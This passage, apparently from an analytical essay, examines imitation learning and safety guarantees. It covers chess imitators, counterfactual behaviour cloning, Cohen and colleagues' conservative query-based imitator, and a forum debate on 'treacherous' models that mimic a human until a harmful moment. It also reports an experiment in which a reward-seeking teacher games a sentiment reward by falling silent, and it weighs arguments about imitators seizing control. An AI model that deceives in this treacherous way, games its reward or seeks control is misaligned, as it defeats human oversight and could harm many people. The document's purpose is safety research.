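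*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this work by distinguishing three ways models can surpass the people they learn from: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The chess effect, in which scattered errors cancel out, is a case of denoising. On the intrinsic and repeated-trial readings, denoising makes the imitation less accurate, because the errors are part of the distribution the imitator should copy.

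A later chess system, Allie, allows a rough comparison between sampling moves and always taking the most likely one. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie and tested several versions of it, along with Maia, in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated about 1100, the version of Allie that sampled its moves performed like a player rated 1134, Maia like one rated 1251, and a version of Allie that always took the most likely move like one rated 1799. But that last version was imitating players rated 2500, so the 665-point gap between the two versions of Allie doesn't come only from how they chose their moves.

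Sampling worked less well at the top, where the sampling version performed at only 2136 against opponents rated about 2500 and made mistakes that strong players don't make. The version's probabilities may have been wrong, so this isn't evidence against fresh samples as a target, but it does show that sampling is sensitive to small errors. A system that gives blunders an extra 1% chance on every move will add at least one blunder to about a third of 40-move games. Allie matched strong players, performing at 2528, only after its designers let it look ahead, with more search in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer.

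Zhang and colleagues want Allie to behave "indistinguishably from a human chess player" and also to play the same move as a human would in the same position. These goals differ for players whose choices vary. Their main accuracy test rewards agreement, because it measures how often Allie's most likely move matches the human's. But the version that played people online at their own level sampled its moves at random, and a high score on the accuracy test doesn't show that sampled moves look human.

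*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Maia-3 model matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie's best version and 51.6% for the original Maia on the same positions. Showing Maia-3 the previous seven positions helped substantially, but showing it 31 helped no further. The current position, together with a few details such as castling rights, determines which moves are legal and how good they are, so the earlier positions probably help by revealing the players' plans. Some of the players' apparent randomness therefore came from a hidden state that the imitator could partly infer.

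### The action the person meant

Some designers remove variation on purpose. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, argue that robots should learn what their human teachers meant, even if the teachers didn't manage to show it. Someone who teaches a robot arm to play air hockey will sometimes miss the puck, and an exact imitator would learn to miss it too. They describe each demonstrated action as

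a = a* + ε

where a* is the action that the teacher intended and ε is an error. Ordinary imitation learning minimises the imitator's divergence from the distribution of a. Sagheb and Losey want to minimise its divergence from the distribution of a*, which nobody has recorded.

Counter-BC assumes that all demonstrations are attempts to convey one consistent policy. It lets the robot replace each demonstrated action with any other action within a distance Δ, and looks for the replacements that make the policy as simple and confident as possible. In experiments with simulated teachers and 20 real people, robots trained this way generally performed better than those trained with existing methods. This is good evidence that the method produces more capable robots, but weaker evidence that it recovers the teachers' intentions, because a robot could also do better by smoothing out choices that its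 teachers made deliberately.

The choice of Δ determines how much variation counts as error. Suppose a clerk awards grants of $480, $510, $495 and $515 for four equivalent applications. With Δ set to $20, the method can explain all four as attempts to award $500, which seems reasonable. Another clerk awards $400 on strict days and $600 on lenient ones. With Δ set to $100, the method can explain both amounts as attempts to award $500, although she has never awarded that amount and may never have meant to. Sagheb and Losey recommend a small Δ for expert teachers and a large one for beginners, so the designer must judge the teacher's skill before the robot can infer what the teacher meant.

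Removing variation also leaves some errors in place. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that about a third of people's excess errors came from stable biases. A method that looks for a consistent policy will keep such errors because they recur every time. Some variation, however, is deliberate. Cohen and colleagues' travel agent varies her recommendations because her clients want variety, and many people in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiments chose to randomise. For such people, the intended action is a fresh sample, so an imitator that always gave the same answer would remove variation they intended.

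## Rare and dangerous actions: which probability a safety guarantee limits

An imitator that approves 66% of requests when the clerk would approve 65% does little harm. The same error matters far more for an action that she would never take and that could ruin the office the first time it happened, such as wiring its reserves to a stranger. Her record contains no such transfers, so the probability the imitator assigns to one depends mostly on which policies it has not ruled out and how much weight it gives each.

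### The same forecast, used differently

Suppose the imitator has two candidate policies left. Under the first, with a weight of 0.99, the clerk never makes the transfer. Under the second, with a weight of 0.01, she makes it half the time. The imitator's *predictive distribution*, which averages over the candidates, gives the transfer a probability of

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

This is a sensible forecast of her next action, but the risk over the next 1,000 steps depends on how the imitator uses it. If it draws every action from this same average, the probability that it makes the transfer at least once is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993. If it draws one candidate at the start and follows it throughout, the risk is about 1%, the chance of drawing the second candidate. The risk is also about 1% if the imitator updates the average after each of its own actions as if the clerk had taken it, because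 each harmless action makes a harmful one less likely later.

All of these imitators make five transfers per 1,000 steps on average. In 100 offices, drawing afresh would spread about 500 transfers over nearly all the offices, while drawing one candidate would concentrate them in about one. The overall frequency of transfers is the same, but if a single transfer ruins an office, drawing afresh would ruin about 99 offices and drawing one candidate would ruin about one. Drawing afresh also produces behaviour that neither candidate predicts, since the clerk would make either about 500 transfers in 1,000 steps or none.

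### Acting on the lowest probability

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues avoid the average altogether. Their imitator does the following at each step:

1. It updates each candidate's weight according to the probabilities that the candidate gave to the actions the human chose herself. The imitator's own actions don't count.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a *top set*. A candidate belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α keeps more candidates.
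3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. If the candidates disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator queries the human, who then chooses the action.

In the office, the lowest probability for the transfer is 0, from the first candidate. The lowest probability for leaving the money alone is 0.5, from the second. The imitator therefore never makes the transfer itself, leaves the money alone half the time, and asks the clerk the other half.

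Each time she answers by leaving the money alone, the second candidate's weight halves relative to the first's. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the second candidate drops out of the top set after 40 harmless answers, which takes about 80 steps on average, and from then on the imitator acts without asking her.

If the second candidate is the true one, the clerk will probably make the transfer soon after the imitator starts asking her. The imitator can't prevent that, because she decides what to do when it queries her. The imitator would wrongly discard the true candidate only if she gave 40 harmless answers in a row, which has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that if the true policy starts with weight w, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Here w is 0.01, so the upper bound on the failure probability is 10⁻¹², very close to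 the exact figure.

Another test used the travel agent who varies her restaurant recommendations, also with α = 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps in one run, her probability of choosing a certain combination of features for one client was 0.222. Candidates in the top set gave that combination probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, so the imitator chose it with the lowest of these, 0.111.

Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator made 487 queries on average, or 1.5% of the steps, and no client ever quit. But clients ask for a recommendation on only three-eighths of the steps, and on the others every candidate agrees that the agent should do nothing. The agent therefore had to handle about 4% of the requests, and the imitator handled the rest.

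### What the theorems limit

While the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability for an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. When the imitator queries her, she chooses with her own probabilities. If θ is the probability of a query, the total probability of action a is therefore at most

π^d(a | h) + θ · π^d(a | h) = (1 + θ) · π^d(a | h)

This is never more than twice her own probability, and it is zero for anything she would never do. Suppose that in every possible situation she has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of making the transfer. Over 32,768 steps, the chance of a transfer is then at most 2 × 32,768 × 10⁻⁹, or about 0.007%.

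Harm that builds up over many steps is harder to limit, because the factors of 1 + θ multiply. With a 10% chance of a query at each of 100 steps, a particular sequence of actions could be up to 1.1¹⁰⁰ (about 13,800) times as likely as under the demonstrator.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem covers any event that a sequence of actions and observations can produce. As the event's probability under the demonstrator falls towards zero, so does the limit on its probability under the imitator, but the limit falls very slowly and its constants are enormous. With the travel agent's numbers, the limit drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), so in practice it constrains only events that she would never cause.

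The theorem about queries has the same weakness. With the travel agent's numbers, it limits the expected sum of θ³ over all steps to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum could not exceed 32,768 in a run of that length anyway. The evidence that the imitator can work with few queries therefore comes from the simulation. Even a finite sum doesn't mean that queries ever stop. If θ fell as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the cubes would add up to only 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and keep making more.

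The guarantee also assumes that the true policy is among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the real person. The theorem about unlikely events also requires the human and the environment to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. A clerk could break this condition if she remembers only her own decisions, or if she becomes careless because the imitator rarely consults her.

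### When the risk belongs to the person

The 0.005 could also have come from a clerk whose policy the imitator knows perfectly. Suppose she is healthy on 99 days out of 100 and would never make the transfer on those days. On the remaining day she is feverish and makes the transfer with probability one half. The opportunity comes once a day, before she does anything else, and her record contains nothing about her health.

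The true policy then gives the transfer a probability of 0.005 each morning. If the true policy is the only candidate left, there is no disagreement and so no reason to query, and the imitator makes the transfer with the same probability. Over 1,000 days, the imitator has a 99.3% chance of making at least one transfer, and she would have the same chance. The office is therefore still likely to fail, even though the imitator satisfies the guarantee exactly.

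The rule of acting on the lowest probability removes the 0.005 when it expresses doubt about which policy is hers, and copies the 0.005 when it is part of her policy. What the guarantee promises therefore depends on how we read π^d(a | h):

- On the intrinsic reading, at the level of her health, her probability on a healthy morning is 0. The imitator takes a risk that she would not take on 99 mornings out of 100.
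- On the repeated-trial reading, with other days as the trials, her frequency of transfers is 0.005 and the imitator matches it.
- On the observer reading, 0.005 is the best forecast from a record without her temperature. With a thermometer, the forecast would be 0 on most mornings and 0.5 on the others.

An imitator that used the thermometer would make just as many transfers in the long run if it copied the clerk every day, but the office could switch it off when she had a fever. People who call the clerk trustworthy presumably mean when she is well, so they would want the guarantee to cover only those days. The formal definition of the demonstrator doesn't specify whether to include the days when she has a fever.

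### The price of a finer description

Recording her temperature makes a more useful guarantee possible. The candidates could instead represent hidden states that the record leaves out, but each bit this adds to the description of the true policy halves that policy's starting weight under the prior that favours short programs.

The clerk's ordinary moods show roughly how much a longer description lowers a policy's weight. Describing her with a single approval rate of 0.65 takes one percentage, or about 7 bits. Describing her moods takes three percentages, one for how often she is lenient and one for how often she approves in each mood. The extra 14 bits divide the true policy's weight by 2¹⁴, or 16,384, and the code that uses them lowers it further.

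The designers have to keep α below the weight of the true policy, so α must shrink too. Cohen and colleagues describe their limit on queries as effectively proportional to the fourth power of 1/w. On that scaling, 14 extra bits make the limit 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, times as large. The actual number of queries may grow much less, since the limit was already far above the number they observed. But the designers can't avoid the larger limit by leaving her moods out. Her decisions on the same day tend to agree, so a policy that gives every request an independent probability of 0.65 isn't hers, and the theorems would no longer apply.

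The problem is worst for someone who believes that the clerk's brain is deterministic and insists that the true policy contain no randomness. Without a record of her brain states, that policy is in effect a list of her decisions. For the true list to be in the top set, α must be so small that the set also contains lists that fit her record equally well but have the opposite next decision. For every action, some list in the set then gives it a probability of zero, so the imitator asks her about everything. A conservative imitator can save her work only if its designers accept some randomness in their description of her.

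Cohen and colleagues suggest reducing this burden by letting the human make all the decisions for a while at the start. If each answer rules out candidates with half the remaining weight, the true policy's weight roughly doubles each time, so 14 extra bits require about 14 answers. In the worst case, though, the candidates are wrong one at a time, and each answer removes only one.

### How many questions the human must answer

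*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum, and the worst case was a major topic in the discussion. Participants mainly worried about *treacherous* models, which predict the human correctly until a moment when a wrong prediction would do great harm.

Paul Christiano described a hard case with N models of a deterministic human, only one of them correct. In a simplified version, each wrong model errs on a different decision, so the imitator may have to ask about nearly every decision to rule out all the wrong models. With 1,000 models, this takes about 1,000 queries, whereas ten would be enough if each query ruled out half the remaining models. Christiano argued that the number of queries could therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, and thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

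Cohen agreed that the hard case was valid but called it "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. He expected most wrong models to fail early and in large groups, which would leave only models able to predict the human well. After that, the overhead would depend on how much weight treacherous models had compared with the correct one.

Vanessa Kosoy turned this comparison into an algorithm for a deterministic human with two possible actions. Let δ be a lower limit on the correct model's prior weight and ε an upper limit on the combined weight of all treacherous models. The imitator takes an action if the models that predict it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts anything else. Otherwise it queries the human.

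At first, each query removes about half the remaining weight, because the two sides are nearly balanced. This takes roughly log₂(1/ε) queries. Once the remaining weight is close to ε, each query removes at least one model of weight δ or more, so there can be only about ε/δ further queries. The total is of the order of

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

Christiano accepted this for deterministic humans. For stochastic humans, he expected the number of queries to be on the order of ε²/δ², since a treacherous model could shift the probabilities slightly without ever making a clear mistake. If ε is 0.001 and δ is one in a million, these formulas give about 1,000 queries for a deterministic human and a million for a stochastic one, ignoring constant factors.

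The difference comes from how much a single answer reveals. One answer eliminates a model that confidently predicts the wrong action. But if the clerk takes some action 1% of the time and a treacherous model predicts it 1.1% of the time, it takes an average of about 146,000 of her answers to make that model 1,000 times less likely relative to the true model. The clerk counts as stochastic here because her record doesn't include her mood.

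Both estimates come from forum comments, and only the deterministic one has a derivation, which is just a sketch. Cohen doubted that it would extend so easily, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to an infinite total. Kosoy's sketch also assumes that predictions are safe as long as no treacherous model contributes to them. Another comment in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless model.

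The larger disagreement was about the ratio ε/δ. Christiano gave significant probability to its being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which no number of queries could handle. He argued that if a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it would be unsurprising if the correct one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the correct model would be shorter, since a treacherous model has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. Neither had a proof, and the practical value of the guarantee depends heavily on who is right.

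### Staying close to a prediction

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues ask whether penalizing a reward-seeking system for departing from an imitator's predictions also keeps the system's behaviour close to that of the people being imitated.

The direction of the KL divergence matters. The penalty limits the divergence from the system to the imitator, and training the imitator on human behaviour reduces the divergence from the human to the imitator. Even if both are tiny, the divergence from the system to the human can be infinite.

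Suppose the clerk would never make the transfer and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.005. Her divergence from the imitator is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from her, because it sometimes makes the transfer and she never does. A system that is certain to make the transfer incurs a penalty of only ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats. If that transfer then counts as evidence about the clerk, the imitator switches to the candidate that makes transfers half the time, and each further transfer adds only 0.69 nats.

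Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar can happen with an ideal predictor that considers every computable model and favours short programs:

1. Take any program that predicts the human, and add an instruction to switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward after some event that has never happened before.
2. The edited program has made exactly the same predictions as the original so far, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other.
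3. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the edited program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
4. A system that waits for the event and then switches therefore pays at most Δ bits of divergence over the rest of its existence.

The total penalty for a 20-bit instruction would be at most 13.9 nats. The penalty depends on how simply someone can describe the event and the reward, not on how safe the human is. More training data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

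They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The system played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A second model rated how positive the student's replies were, and higher ratings earned the system more reward. Mixtral was also the imitator, and the system could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats in total over the whole conversation.

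With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The system used much of its budget at the start. After that, Mixtral gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent used very little more. With 10 nats, the system did the same thing less completely. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it picked Mixtral's own teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

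If a policy always takes an action that the imitator takes with probability p, its divergence from the imitator is ln(1/p), so 10 nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the system stayed within 10 nats of the imitator's predictions but moved more than 10 nats away from actual human behavior. They didn't measure how often people do this, so this remains a plausible guess. The experiment does show that a reward-seeking system can push a predictor into a simple pattern with little divergence. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general, as the proof requires.

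Their solution is to replace the predictor with an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any policy in the top set. As long as the true policy is in that set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. A system's divergence from the human is therefore no greater than its divergence from the imitator. In the office example, the imitator would give the transfer a probability of zero, so the penalty would be infinite. The system would sometimes have to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues think that several separately trained models might approximate the top set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

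These results are a problem for the observer reading if the imitator itself is the observer. Its 0.005 is then part of the clerk's action distribution, so a system that stays close to the prediction is close to her by definition, yet the transfers would still happen. A defender of this reading can avoid the problem by defining the guarantee relative to a better-informed observer, such as a colleague who knows that the clerk would never make the transfer. On the intrinsic reading, the guarantee refers to the clerk herself, and the 0.005 is an error.

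### What a frequency of zero allows

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation is safe because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and because very few people who did would accept extinction. When a draft appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, Matthew Barnett objected to the first claim on the grounds that nobody has ever had the ability to take control, so we have "zero data" on what a person with that ability would do.

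On the repeated-trial reading, this is a dispute about the reference class. More than 100 billion people have lived and none has taken total control, so the frequency over all human lives is zero. Among people who had the means to take it, the frequency is undefined, because there have been no such people. An imitator that can do much more than any human belongs in the second class. Even if historians found 300 people in a comparable position who had all refrained, a true rate of 1% would produce that record about 5% of the time.

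On the intrinsic reading, great power would change a person's situation and could change their propensities, so the historical zero is weak evidence about anyone's propensity to use such power. Evidence about what people want is more relevant. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the draft, argued that people gain little from more wealth beyond a certain point, and that someone who allowed extinction would lose their own family and friends. Barnett agreed that the vast majority of people wouldn't want extinction, but he thought that over 10% would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could. Their exchange supports Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction much better than it supports any claim that people wouldn't seize control.

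Given all this, an observer should assign a typical person a very low but nonzero probability of accepting extinction. Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some extremists do want human extinction or mass death. Grilo answered that such groups are unlikely to train the most capable models, and that the leading models imitate most people. But a model that learns from a whole population also learns the behaviour of its rare members. If one person in 10,000 would take some catastrophic action, an imitator that draws a new person at each of 10,000 opportunities has a 63% chance of taking it at least once. An imitator that draws one person at random and imitates them throughout has a 0.01% chance.

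A policy with a small chance of taking control and allowing extinction is very hard to detect in advance, although an imitator that had already done so would be easy to distinguish from a human. If a human's probability of taking such an action is zero and the imitator's is one in a billion, the imitator's extra log loss is about one billionth of a nat per decision. A judge who saw one decision would identify the imitator correctly 50.00000005% of the time. Over a billion decisions, the imitator would have a 63% chance of taking the action at least once, so training it to be indistinguishable from a human in any practical test would not rule this out.

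One of the six counterarguments in the paper concerns the same kind of rare exception. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn "do this optimally" in some situations because it is a simpler rule than "do this as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that predictors have to fit all their data, and that a model that acts like a human in most situations and optimally in a few special ones would be cumbersome. The proof about edited programs gives a way to measure this: if an exception takes 20 bits to describe, the program with that exception keeps about a millionth of the original program's weight.

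A one-in-a-million chance of following the exception may be an acceptable risk for an imitator that settles on one candidate and follows it for its whole existence. But language models usually use their own earlier words as evidence only within a single conversation. If each of a million conversations were a separate draw with that same chance, the probability of following the exception in at least one of them would again be about 63%.
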